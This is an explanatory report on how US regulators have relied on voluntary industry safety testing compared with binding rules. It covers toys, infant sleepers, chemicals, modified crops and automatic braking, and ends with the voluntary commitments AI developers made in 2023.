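In 2009 Mattel and Fisher-Price agreed to pay $2.3 million for violating the lead-paint ban, but denied having done so knowingly. The penalty was about $1.15 for each of the 2 million toys involved.

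### The industry asks for a law

At the June 2007 hearing, Keithley had argued that the CPSC already had enough authority and needed only more money. He said no government testing system could cope with the number of products on sale. He also pointed out that toys caused very few deaths, whereas motor vehicles killed 46 in every million children under ten each year. But deaths are a poor measure of the harm from lead, which more often impairs children's learning than kills them.

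On 6 September, less than twelve weeks after that hearing, the Toy Industry Association's board endorsed compulsory safety testing and inspection. It had commercial reasons to do so. In an August Gallup poll, 65% of Americans said they were trying to avoid Chinese products, and most toys were made in China. Senators had also introduced bills to strengthen the CPSC, and toy makers that supported testing could hope to influence the details of those bills.

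GAO found that industries sometimes ask for binding standards to make competitors follow rules they have been ignoring, or to override conflicting state laws. Cigarette lighter makers, for example, asked the CPSC in 2001 to make their voluntary standard mandatory because many imported lighters did not meet it.

### What the 2008 law required

Congress enacted the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act on 14 August 2008. CPSC commissioner Robert Adler described its aim as making the agency "the fence at the top of the hill, not the ambulance at the bottom" (*Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, 2011).

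| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Toy standard | Voluntary | Binding |
| Independent testing | The maker's choice, or a retailer's condition | Compulsory for children's products, at a laboratory the CPSC has accredited |
| Certificate of compliance | Some retailers asked for proof | Compulsory, based on the laboratory's tests |
| Lead in paint | At most 0.06% by weight | A lower limit |

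A maker must test a new product before sale, test again after any material change, and repeat the tests regularly while production continues. The repeat tests matter because a supplier can change its paint after the first batch has passed. The CPSC does not approve each toy before sale, but the Act goes further than the 1966 car law, under which carmakers certify their own vehicles without an independent test.

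ASTM still revises the toy standard through its voluntary process, and the latest version the CPSC has accepted is legally binding. One update took effect in April 2024, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024). For many other household goods, the 1981 preference for voluntary standards remained in force.

### Small makers and the 2011 changes

Small manufacturers objected to the cost of independent tests. Suppose testing a toy costs $500. A company that makes 100 of them has to add $5 to the price of each, while one that makes 100,000 has to add half a cent. The test may be equally useful in both cases, but the small company is much more likely to drop the product or close.

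The CPSC's analysis found that its testing rule would probably have a significant impact on a substantial number of small businesses. Critics claimed the tests would raise the prices of children's products by 15% to 50%. Adler, who had voted for the rule, complained that they gave no evidence or sources for these figures. He accepted that very small firms needed help, but he thought most larger companies already met or exceeded the rule's requirements and would mainly have to start using accredited laboratories.

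In August 2011 Congress passed a law that eased the testing requirements somewhat. It required the CPSC to look for cheaper alternatives for businesses with under $1 million in annual sales that made fewer than 7,500 units of a product, and to ask the public how to reduce costs for everyone. It also let manufacturers test "representative" samples instead of "random" ones.

An earlier draft would have stopped work on the testing rule until the agency completed a cost-benefit analysis and other steps, but it met strong opposition and never reached a vote in the full House. The milder version passed the House by 421 votes to 2. Two commissioners wanted to propose the testing rule again in light of the new law, but they lost, and the CPSC approved the rule in October 2011. This was 38 months after the original Act, in which Congress had allowed 15 months.

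### Recalls before and after the Act

QIMA, a company that sells product testing, reports that toy recalls fell from 172 in 2008 to fewer than 20 a year since 2018, a drop of almost 90%. The figures cover every kind of hazard, so they don't show how far recalls for lead fell. The comparison also starts just after a scandal, when companies and officials were looking unusually hard for bad toys.

Recall figures include only the dangerous products that someone has found, which may be a small share of those on sale. Toy safety would probably have improved somewhat without the Act, since Mattel had started testing every batch in 2007. But compulsory testing very likely contributed to the drop in recalls, because lead in paint is easy to measure and the Act extended independent tests to makers that no large retailer had been checking.

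### Inclined sleepers, 2009 to 2022

The 2008 Act also required the CPSC to make voluntary standards for durable infant products, such as cribs, mandatory. It had to do this one product at a time, and a new kind of product could be left without a rule that covered it. In October 2009 Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. Paediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep on a firm crib mattress, and researchers studying car seats had warned that sleeping at an angle could interfere with breathing.

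The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on company documents and interviews, found that Fisher-Price had no research showing that the angle of its inclined sleeper was safe. The company had tested the sleeper with 62 infants and consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician. Its internal safety committee had warned three times that the company needed research on the baby's position. No law required Fisher-Price to show the CPSC any evidence about the angle before launch.

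In 2010 the CPSC proposed limiting the incline of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price objected that this would ban products that did not pose the risks the rule was meant to address. The agency then excluded inclined sleepers from the rule and suggested that ASTM cover them in a separate voluntary standard. A Fisher-Price engineer led the ASTM committee that wrote that standard.

In 2012 Fisher-Price learned that a 15-week-old baby had died in a Rock 'n Play. In May 2015 ASTM published its standard for such sleepers, with a maximum angle of 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's. CPSC officials said ASTM had no written rationale for the figure. Participants in early discussions had apparently taken the 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a safety margin. Another maker, Dorel, later said it had consulted no doctor or scientist about its own sleepers because it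 relied on ASTM's expertise.

By February 2018 Fisher-Price had told the CPSC of 14 deaths, but it denied that its Rock 'n Play sleeper had caused any of them. It cited extra bedding and babies rolling over. Its consultants calculated that the sleeper had a lower death rate than cribs. The CPSC rejected the comparison, partly because it relied on crib sales. Families hand cribs down and buy them second-hand, so sales understate the number in use and make the death rate per crib look too high.

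The CPSC commissioned a $248,000 study of inclined sleepers, while Fisher-Price earned at least $200 million from its own, the Rock 'n Play. In May 2018 the agency issued a general warning about inclined sleepers but did not name the Rock 'n Play, because federal law restricted what it could disclose about a manufacturer. In early 2019 it accidentally sent Consumer Reports data that identified the product. The magazine linked at least 29 deaths to the sleeper and contacted the agency and the company. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April 2019. The CPSC's study, completed that September, found that none of the inclined sleepers it examined were safe for infant sleep.

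The House Committee on Oversight and Reform blamed much of the delay on the CPSC's weak powers. The agency could not order a quick recall. But it was also partly responsible, because in 2010 it proposed a limit that would have kept the Rock 'n Play off the market and then exempted the product.

A CPSC rule limiting the incline of sleep surfaces to ten degrees in products for babies up to five months old took effect in June 2022. By then, Congress had passed a separate ban on inclined sleepers for babies up to a year old, which came into force on 12 November 2022, according to CPSC's *Ban of Inclined Sleepers for Infants* (2023).

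Fisher-Price repeated its recall in January 2023. CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers* (2023) cites about 100 reported deaths, including at least eight after the first recall. Fisher-Price said that in some cases it could not confirm what had happened or whether the product was a Rock 'n Play.

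## Chemical makers' agreements to test their products

Starting in 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked chemical companies to volunteer safety data through three programmes. Two covered chemicals already on sale, to catch up on tests that nobody had required earlier. The third, for nanoscale materials, also covered substances still in the laboratory. Each was an explicit bargain in which companies offered data and the agency kept in reserve its power to order tests.

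### Why EPA asked for volunteers

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA order tests, but the agency found the power hard to use. As GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) explains, a company planning a new chemical had to notify EPA and hand over any safety data it already had, but it did not have to run tests. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and their makers did not have to test them either unless the agency wrote a rule requiring it.

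To write such a rule, EPA had to show that the existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and substantial exposure was likely. Showing a risk was difficult without the data the tests would have produced. A rule took 2 to 10 years to finish, and by 2007 EPA had required tests for only about 200 chemicals.

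### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 EPA checked what information was public about chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. It looked for six basic kinds of data, such as short-term toxicity, effects on reproduction and harm to wildlife. According to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, 43% of the chemicals had none of the six, and only 7% had all six.

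That October the agency launched the High Production Volume Challenge and wrote to manufacturers asking them to sponsor their chemicals. It had designed the programme with the environmental group Environmental Defense and the American Chemistry Council, the trade association behind the industry's Responsible Care safety code. A sponsor summarised the existing data on a chemical and published a plan for filling the gaps. EPA and the public then had 120 days to comment before the sponsor ran any tests and submitted a final set of data. Companies could also take part through a parallel international programme. EPA warned that it might impose test rules on chemicals without a sponsor, which became known as orphans.

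The original list had 2,782 chemicals, but EPA removed 425, mostly because production had fallen, and governments sponsored another 193. Companies sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, or 88%, according to Denison's *High Hopes, Low Marks* (2007), a review for Environmental Defense.

The sponsors were much slower to finish the work. The original deadline for final data was the end of 2004. In July 2007, according to the sponsors or the international programme, the data were complete for 959 chemicals, about half of those sponsored and 44% of those eligible. The American Chemistry Council was nevertheless claiming complete data for more than 2,200. EPA had reported a similar number in 2004, but that was a broad count of chemicals with sponsors.

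Denison gave the industry a D overall. He was a campaigner, but his organisation had helped create the Challenge, and in a 2004 press release, Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors*, he called the programme "incredibly successful". Even in 2007 he acknowledged that it was publishing basic hazard data on more chemicals, in much less time, than any earlier effort.

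The regulatory threat was weak. In December 2000 EPA proposed a test rule for 37 unsponsored, or "orphan", chemicals. The final rule, issued in March 2006, covered only 17, and EPA then dropped one more. The remaining 16 were 6% of the 265 orphans. As late as January 2012, *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) commented on a proposal to deal with the last 45. A company that ignored the Challenge in 1998 could therefore have waited more than a decade for an order to test.

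Companies were less willing to sponsor chemicals that reached high volumes after the Challenge began. In 2005 the American Chemistry Council and other trade associations announced a programme for these chemicals, without EPA. By July 2007 companies had sponsored 231 of the 574 eligible chemicals, or 40%, compared with 88% in the original Challenge. The original Challenge was backed by a government request and a weak threat of rules, which may explain part of the difference.

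### Old studies, estimates and few new tests

Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the missing or required data items. They planned to take 50 to 60% from existing studies and to estimate most of the rest. Some estimates came from computer models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. Sponsors based others on test results for similar chemicals, and they grouped about 80% of their chemicals for this purpose.

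EPA's guidance allowed these methods, which saved money and laboratory animals. Animal welfare groups commented on 62% of the early plans, often to argue against new tests, so reluctance alone does not explain the small amount of testing. But sponsors had a financial reason to apply the methods too broadly. EPA or Environmental Defense said that more testing or information was needed, or might be needed, for 83% of the plans they had reviewed. At least one of them disputed the grouping in nearly half of the plans that grouped chemicals.

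Denison also graded the plans, and his average mark fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. These were one organisation's marks for first drafts, which many sponsors later revised. However, EPA found gaps in at least two of the first five supposedly final data sets it assessed. EPA was also slow to comment on the plans. In July 2007 it had not commented on any of the last 31 plans whose comment period had ended, and it was more than six months late on 21 of them.

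The Challenge's biggest success was making old studies public. By 2004 sponsors had reported on about 11,600 existing studies, of which 6,801 (59%) had not been public before. Companies had evidently done a lot of testing in private, but each could choose which studies to submit. Denison wanted a rule requiring sponsors to report every result, whatever method they used.

By December 2006, EPA had used the data to run 755 chemicals through an automated screen, which put 213 of them in the highest-priority group for closer study. The screen could not rank another 272, partly because their data were incomplete or ambiguous. In September 2007, EPA posted its first hazard reviews, of 101 chemicals (EPA, 2014). But sponsors had promised only to supply data, not to restrict a chemical if the results were bad. EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk before it could impose restrictions itself, and GAO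 doubted that the data would be enough to do that.

### The children's programme

In December 2000 EPA announced a pilot of the Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program, which asked for more detailed information on fewer chemicals. EPA chose 23 chemicals that monitoring had detected in human tissue, food, drinking water or air. By June 2001, 35 companies and 10 groups of companies had volunteered to sponsor 20 of them. EPA said that one of the remaining three was a pesticide, which came under a different law, and that companies no longer made the other two.

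The programme had three tiers, each with more demanding studies than the one before. A sponsor first submitted what it knew about a chemical's toxicity, children's exposure to it and the resulting risk. A panel of scientists reviewed the submission, and EPA decided whether studies from the next tier were needed. Sponsors committed to only one tier at a time, so they could then continue or stop.

The results come from *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011), a review by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog.

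| Outcome by 2011 | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| No company sponsored the chemical | 3 |
| The sponsor never submitted first-tier information | 5 |
| EPA never decided whether it needed more | 2 |
| EPA asked for higher-tier studies and did not get them | 7 |
| EPA had all the data it needed | 6 |

EPA asked for further studies on seven chemicals and received none. The seven included benzene, toluene and two forms of xylene, all widely used solvents. In 2007, GAO reported that one sponsor had agreed to go on to the second tier, but the inspector general later found no sponsor that had supplied the studies.

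The other three were flame retardants, and their makers had a better reason for declining. Two were going out of production. For the third, decabromodiphenyl ether, EPA tried to negotiate a binding agreement to test. Before the agency could issue a test rule, the sponsor promised to withdraw the chemical from the market. Ending sales can protect children better than another study would, but the sponsor made this promise only after EPA had started to move beyond voluntary requests.

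The five sponsors that submitted nothing dropped out because EPA stopped paying for the expert panels and they chose not to pay for the reviews themselves. Sponsors and EPA also caused long delays. The sponsors of benzene and toluene took more than four years to submit their first-tier information, about three years longer than EPA had expected. EPA took almost three years to decide what else it needed on decabromodiphenyl ether.

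Even if every chemical maker had cooperated fully, large gaps would have remained, because EPA chose chemicals that already had plenty of data instead of those most likely to harm children. It considered phthalates, which were used in plastic toys, but left them out because other agencies were studying them. Congress restricted six phthalates in toys in the same 2008 law that made toy testing mandatory. EPA also left out bisphenol A, a chemical in baby bottles, because it did not appear in the monitoring data.

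The inspector general concluded that the programme had failed, and blamed EPA as well as the companies. EPA had said at the start that it would consider test rules for chemicals without sponsors, but it never issued one under the programme. It also posted technical data online without explaining them to parents. EPA agreed that a voluntary programme "with no strongly integrated regulatory component" had not been a successful model. A few years earlier, the American Chemistry Council had told EPA that the pilot was going well and needed only minor changes. The American Academy of Pediatrics had told the agency that the pilot was failing.

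### Nanoscale materials

Nanoscale materials contain particles that measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. These particles can be stronger or more reactive than larger pieces of the same substance, and may pose different risks. In January 2008 EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. Its Basic Program asked companies for information they already had, and its In-Depth Program asked them to help produce new test data.

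EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had submitted information on 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to do so. Only four companies had joined the In-Depth Program, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

The agency estimated that about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale were missing from the Basic Program. This figure is rough because the agency drew its list from two imperfect databases, one of which did not separate commercial products from research samples. If each underlying chemical is counted once, regardless of how many sizes and shapes it came in, nearly two-thirds were missing. Many of the materials that companies did report existed only for research, and very few submissions included toxicity studies.

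EPA still called the programme a success so far. It had learned how companies handled these materials and found several that should have notified it about their carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that the law treated as new chemicals. But it also concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test". A similar British scheme, which began in September 2006, had received just 11 submissions by late 2008, two of them from academic institutions.

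In January 2017 EPA published a rule requiring companies to report on the nanoscale materials they made or processed. They had to give the amounts produced, the uses, the likely exposure and any health and safety information that they had or could reasonably obtain. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) states that companies did not have to do testing. They also did not have to repeat information they had already given to the voluntary programme. The rule took effect that August, after a delay. EPA had thus made the Basic Program's request compulsory, eight years after finding that most nanoscale materials were missing from that program, but it did not require the In-Depth Program's tests.

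### Existing data and new tests

In all three programmes, companies supplied information they already had more readily than they agreed to run new tests.

| Programme | Existing information | New tests or studies |
|---|---|---|
| High Production Volume Challenge | Initial submissions for 80% of sponsored chemicals | Proposed for under 10% of data items |
| Children's programme | First-tier submissions for 15 of 20 sponsored chemicals | Higher-tier studies for none of the 7 chemicals where EPA asked |
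| Nanoscale programme | 29 companies and associations | 4 companies |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the programmes. The Challenge's figure is low partly because EPA encouraged alternatives to testing. But that doesn't explain most of the refusals in the children's programme, and in the nanoscale programme EPA was openly looking for companies willing to test.

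Cost is the obvious reason for companies to summarise old studies rather than run new ones, since a new animal study needs a laboratory and can take years. Companies also know what their old studies found, but a new test may reveal a danger. The 1976 Act required a company to tell EPA about any information that reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk, and the company could then face restrictions or lawsuits over a chemical it was already selling. A programme that mostly collects existing data can therefore look well supported while leaving the least-studied hazards untested.

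### The 2016 chemicals law

In June 2016 Congress overhauled the 1976 Act through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. EPA can now order a company to test a chemical when it needs the data to assess the risk. It no longer has to write a full rule in every case, or first show that the chemical may be dangerous or that exposure is substantial. It must explain why it needs the data and limit animal testing. These changes removed the main obstacles that had led the agency to rely on voluntary testing.

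Congress also required EPA to review chemicals already on sale, starting with high-priority ones, and set deadlines for the work. For new chemicals, the old system had resembled the 1938 drug law, because a company could start production if the government did not act in time. Since 2016, EPA has had to decide on a new chemical's risk before production can begin. But the law still sets no standard list of tests that every new chemical must pass.

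The American Chemistry Council supported the reform. Some industry representatives had wanted reform for years, and Nanowerk's *EPA, industry score low on toxics test* (2007) reported that the Challenge's poor results were adding to the pressure for new legislation. Companies had a commercial interest in a federal system that customers trusted. Large exporters were already producing more safety data for Europe, where a law in force since 2007 required information on chemicals that a company made or imported in quantities of at least a tonne a year.

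Differing state laws gave chemical makers another reason to want federal standards, as they had for other industries. While EPA was still gathering data, states began to act on their own, and by 2011 eight had banned some uses of bisphenol A, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. The 2016 Act gave industry part of what it wanted by limiting states' power to restrict chemicals that EPA had assessed, but it left many existing state rules in place.

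## Modified crops and automatic braking, where voluntary arrangements lasted

The chemical programmes got few new tests out of companies, and Congress eventually made it easier for EPA to order them. Two other American arrangements held up much better. Developers of genetically modified crops have shown safety data to the FDA since the 1990s without being legally required to. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic brakes to nearly all their new cars, and by 2023 all twenty had done it.

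### How the FDA reviews modified crops

The arrangement for crops rests on a policy the FDA issued in 1992. Maryanski, Flamm and Kahl, in *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties*, explain that it covers food from any new variety, including varieties that breeders produce by traditional methods. For genetically modified plants, the policy recommended that developers consult the agency before selling the food. A consultation has four steps:

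1. The developer meets FDA staff early on to discuss scientific and legal questions.
2. It assesses the new food, usually by comparing it with the ordinary version, and sends the agency a summary of the results.
3. FDA scientists review the summary and may ask for more data.
4. The FDA closes the consultation once it considers every safety and legal question resolved, and adds the crop to a public inventory.

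The FDA doesn't test the food itself, and it doesn't approve the food when it closes a consultation. Developers can also consult the FDA about a new protein while a crop is still in field trials. FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* explains that this early review covers only small amounts that reach the food supply by accident. The FDA still expects a developer that decides to sell the crop to go through the full consultation.

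By April 2019 the FDA had taken part in 184 consultations since the programme began in 1995, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019), or fewer than eight a year. The main evidence that developers don't skip the process is the agency's own statement, in *Submissions on Bioengineered New Plant Varieties*, that they have "routinely" consulted since 1992. FDA's *Final Biotechnology Consultations* can't confirm this, because it lists only completed consultations and would omit a crop whose developer never came forward.

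In January 2001 the FDA proposed to close that gap by requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling a modified food, though they still would not have needed its approval. The agency never finalized the rule, so consultation remains voluntary.

Critics have worried more about the quality of the reviews than about companies skipping them. In 2003 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, examined 14 of the consultation files and found that companies had not always supplied extra data when the FDA asked for them. The sample was small, and a missing study doesn't mean that a food was dangerous. But the finding shows that even when participation is high, an agency that cannot require a consultation has trouble insisting on a particular test within one.

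### StarLink maize and the reasons developers consult

Modified crops that produce their own pesticide also need a licence from the EPA. In 1998 the agency licensed StarLink, an insect-resistant maize from the company that became Aventis CropScience, for animal feed only. StarLink contained a protein that broke down slowly in digestion tests, and the EPA could not rule out that it would cause allergies in people.

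In September 2000 a laboratory working for environmental groups found StarLink maize in taco shells. Farmers and grain merchants had not kept it apart from maize meant for people. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and Aventis gave up its licence. Federal health investigators later tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the StarLink protein had caused the reactions.

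The binding rule made the response simple. StarLink was not permitted in human food, so nobody had to prove it was harmful before removing it. But the rule had not kept the maize out of food, and outsiders discovered the breach. The EPA had relied on thousands of farmers and merchants to keep apart two kinds of grain that look the same.

Several pressures probably lead developers to consult the FDA voluntarily. There are few developers, so a holdout would be conspicuous. Many foreign governments require approval before import, so a developer hoping to export has to prepare much of the same safety data anyway. Grain buyers avoid crops that could get a shipment rejected. Mistakes can also be expensive, as in the StarLink case, when farmers sued over the damage to the maize market.

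Developers also have a legal reason to consult FDA. Selling a modified food is illegal if it contains a new substance that counts as an unapproved additive. FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* presents consultation as a way to settle such questions before a food goes on sale. A developer that skips consultation risks having to withdraw a crop after farmers have planted it.

No study cited here separates these motives, but one example suggests that the EPA's licences are not the whole explanation. Calyxt consulted the FDA about a gene-edited soybean mentioned in Daily Intake, even though the edit changed the soybean's oil and did not make it produce a pesticide.

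### The braking promise of 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver and then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. In September 2015 NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, challenged the industry to make the technology standard.

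By March 2016, twenty companies with more than 99% of the American market had agreed to fit automatic brakes to virtually all cars and light trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds when loaded, which in practice meant 95% of them. The deadline was the production year starting in September 2022, or 2025 for heavier pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds (IIHS, 2016).

The performance requirement was modest, since a car could hit the obstacle and still pass. IIHS ran track tests at 12 and 25 mph, and a car passed if the system cut its speed by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. The companies themselves attested that their cars met this standard, so the promise involved less outside checking than a full voluntary testing regime. But they had to report their progress every year, and the results were public.

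| Year ending 31 August | Companies newly counted as meeting the target | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Volvo | 4 |
| 2020 | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen | 10 |
| 2021 | Ford, Honda | 12 |
| 2022 | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis | 15 |
| 2023 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche | 20 |

About 30% of the companies' new vehicles had automatic emergency braking in 2017. The share reached about half in 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. Some companies were already at or near full coverage in the first year of reporting, with Tesla at 100% and Mercedes-Benz at 96%.

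Other automakers moved late. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that five of the twenty still fitted the system to fewer than half of their vehicles. Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, went from 43% in 2021 to 96% in 2022. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows four companies, including General Motors, at between 70% and 75% in 2022 and at 96% or more a year later. Such a jump in the final year is hard to explain without the deadline.

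The insurers' institute also kept raising the requirements for its safety awards, which carmakers like to advertise. It had rewarded pedestrian detection for several years and added a night-time test for its top award in 2023. Consumer Reports gave extra points for automatic braking that worked at motorway speeds. A company that wanted good ratings therefore had to do more than the promise required.

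The 95% target applied to a company's total production, which let some products lag far behind. General Motors still met it in 2023 when the heavier vehicles were included, although only 6% of its pickups and vans between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds had automatic braking. Ford had equipped 78% of its vehicles in that class, and Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs.

### What the promise achieved

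IIHS forecast in 2016 that the promise would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and later raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. Its research had found that automatic braking with a warning system cut rear-end crashes by about half. Both forecasts were made before 2025 and are not counts of crashes the promise actually prevented.

Even the higher forecast is small compared with the nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes that police recorded in 2019 alone, partly because the original estimate counted only the benefit of getting the brakes three years sooner than a regulation could have required them. New cars also make up a small part of the traffic in any year.

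Some carmakers would have fitted automatic braking without promising to, partly because NHTSA's rating programme for new cars encouraged it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) allows a rough comparison with two earlier technologies, electronic stability control and rear-view cameras, which had reached only about 70% of vehicles while the agency relied on ratings to promote them. Automatic braking reached about 90% of new vehicles in 2022.

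On that comparison, the promise added about 20 percentage points. But only about 65% of new vehicles passed the braking tests in NHTSA's ratings, which were harder than the tests in the promise. The promise seems to have done more to spread basic systems than good ones.

### Consumer groups' objections

In January 2016, two months before the carmakers' announcement, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to require automatic braking. They wanted a third feature, which the carmakers' promise left out, that adds force when a driver brakes too gently. They also argued that promises and ratings could not replace a safety standard because the government could not enforce them.

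Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, attacked the agreement on the day it was announced. In the center's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking Deal a Safety Sellout* (2016), he pointed out that the government could not order a recall if a company broke the agreement. He compared hitting a parked car at 12 mph to hitting a barrier at 6 mph, a crash that kills nobody. He also objected that companies could keep selling automatic braking as an expensive option until 2022.

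The complaint about price had some merit. In late 2017, Consumer Federation of America's *Automatic Emergency Braking, A Technological Vaccine* called the first progress figures good news for buyers of luxury cars but unfortunate for everyone else. Ford's optional seat belts of 1956 had likewise protected only the people who paid for them. But the braking promise had a deadline, after which buyers of cheap cars got automatic braking too.

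Ditlow called the agreement a "secret" deal, which was only partly fair. The negotiations included carmakers, their trade associations, the insurers' institute and two governments, but no consumer groups. However, NHTSA put minutes of the meetings in a public file, and several consumer groups had a separate meeting in January 2016.

NHTSA missed the legal deadline for answering the petition, and the groups sued, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*. The agency denied the petition in January 2017. Its explanation in the Federal Register (2017) relied heavily on the promise. The agency argued that the promise and the ratings together would produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of a regulation, and would produce them sooner. It also feared that fixed requirements would hold back a fast-changing technology,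 and said it could write a rule later if necessary.

So the promise did displace regulation, at least for a time, though how long is harder to say. NHTSA wrote that new rules often took six to ten years from research to full effect, so a rule begun in 2016 would have taken full effect between 2022 and 2026. The rule the agency eventually wrote had a 2029 deadline.

A braking rule for cars might have been slow even without the voluntary agreement. Large trucks were too heavy to be covered by the agreement, and NHTSA had agreed in October 2015 to start work on a braking rule for them. It did not propose one until June 2023, about three weeks after it announced its proposal for cars. The comparison is imperfect because trucks raise different engineering problems.

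### The 2024 rule

Congress stopped relying on automakers' voluntary commitment in November 2021, when it ordered the transport department to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA issued the rule in the spring of 2024 under the 1966 car-safety Act. The agency argued that most deaths, injuries and damage occurred at speeds above 25 mph, the highest speed tested under the commitment.

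| | 2016 promise | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or 5 mph in two | Avoid any contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests, in daylight and darkness |
| Top speed at which the brakes must act | 25 mph, the fastest test | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of production | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
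| If a company falls short | Bad publicity | Legal penalties and recalls |
| Main deadline | Production year starting September 2022 | September 2029 |

NHTSA expected its automatic braking rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Its *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* put the cost at $354 million a year, assuming that most cars would need only better software and about 5% would need an extra radar sensor.

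Carmakers disputed that assumption. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the standard "practically impossible with available technology" and said only one car in NHTSA's tests had met the stopping requirements. It wanted the European approach, which accepts a system that makes a crash less severe without preventing it. It also warned that the no-contact requirement could have unsafe side effects. NHTSA made minor changes in November 2024 but kept the requirement.

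The association then asked a federal court to strike down the rule, as Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) announced. The association cited the industry's 2016 promise as proof of good faith and insisted that it did not oppose automatic braking. The lawsuit fits a pattern that Mashaw and Harfst described in 2017, in which carmakers seldom fought rules that required what they were already doing. The 2024 rule required much more than most cars could do.

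*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites early tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for evidence on whether the requirements were practicable and how often cars braked for no reason.

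This differs markedly from the agency's view in 2024, when it reported that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid a crash at speeds above those in its tests at the time. Both findings can be true, since a rule for every new car has to work for the weakest systems as well as the best. But it is not entirely clear whether the agency was too optimistic in 2024 or is too lenient now.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group found it remarkable that carmakers could not be ready by 2029 when 90% of new cars already had some form of automatic braking. That figure only weakly supports its case, because it includes systems that meet only the low standard of 2016. The 2029 deadline stays in force unless NHTSA finalises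 the extension, and the public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is formally published.

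## What AI developers have agreed to let governments test

AI developers have made several sets of safety promises since July 2023, but few are as easy to check as carmakers' 2016 promise to fit a particular device to 95% of their vehicles by a fixed date. Some of the developers' promises are broad statements of intent, while others give government scientists access to unreleased models. In every published agreement, the developer keeps the final decision on whether to release a model.

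### From the White House to Seoul, 2023 to 2024

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that President Biden met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May that year. On 21 July those four companies, with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, announced voluntary commitments. They promised to test new models by "red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests would cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others, and the companies would publish reports on what each model could and could not do safely.

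The July testing commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was exempt. The companies agreed to use some outside testers but did not promise to let the government test anything. O'Brien and Miller pointed out in their report on the announcement that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

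Eight more companies joined in September, agreeing to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The companies intended these commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

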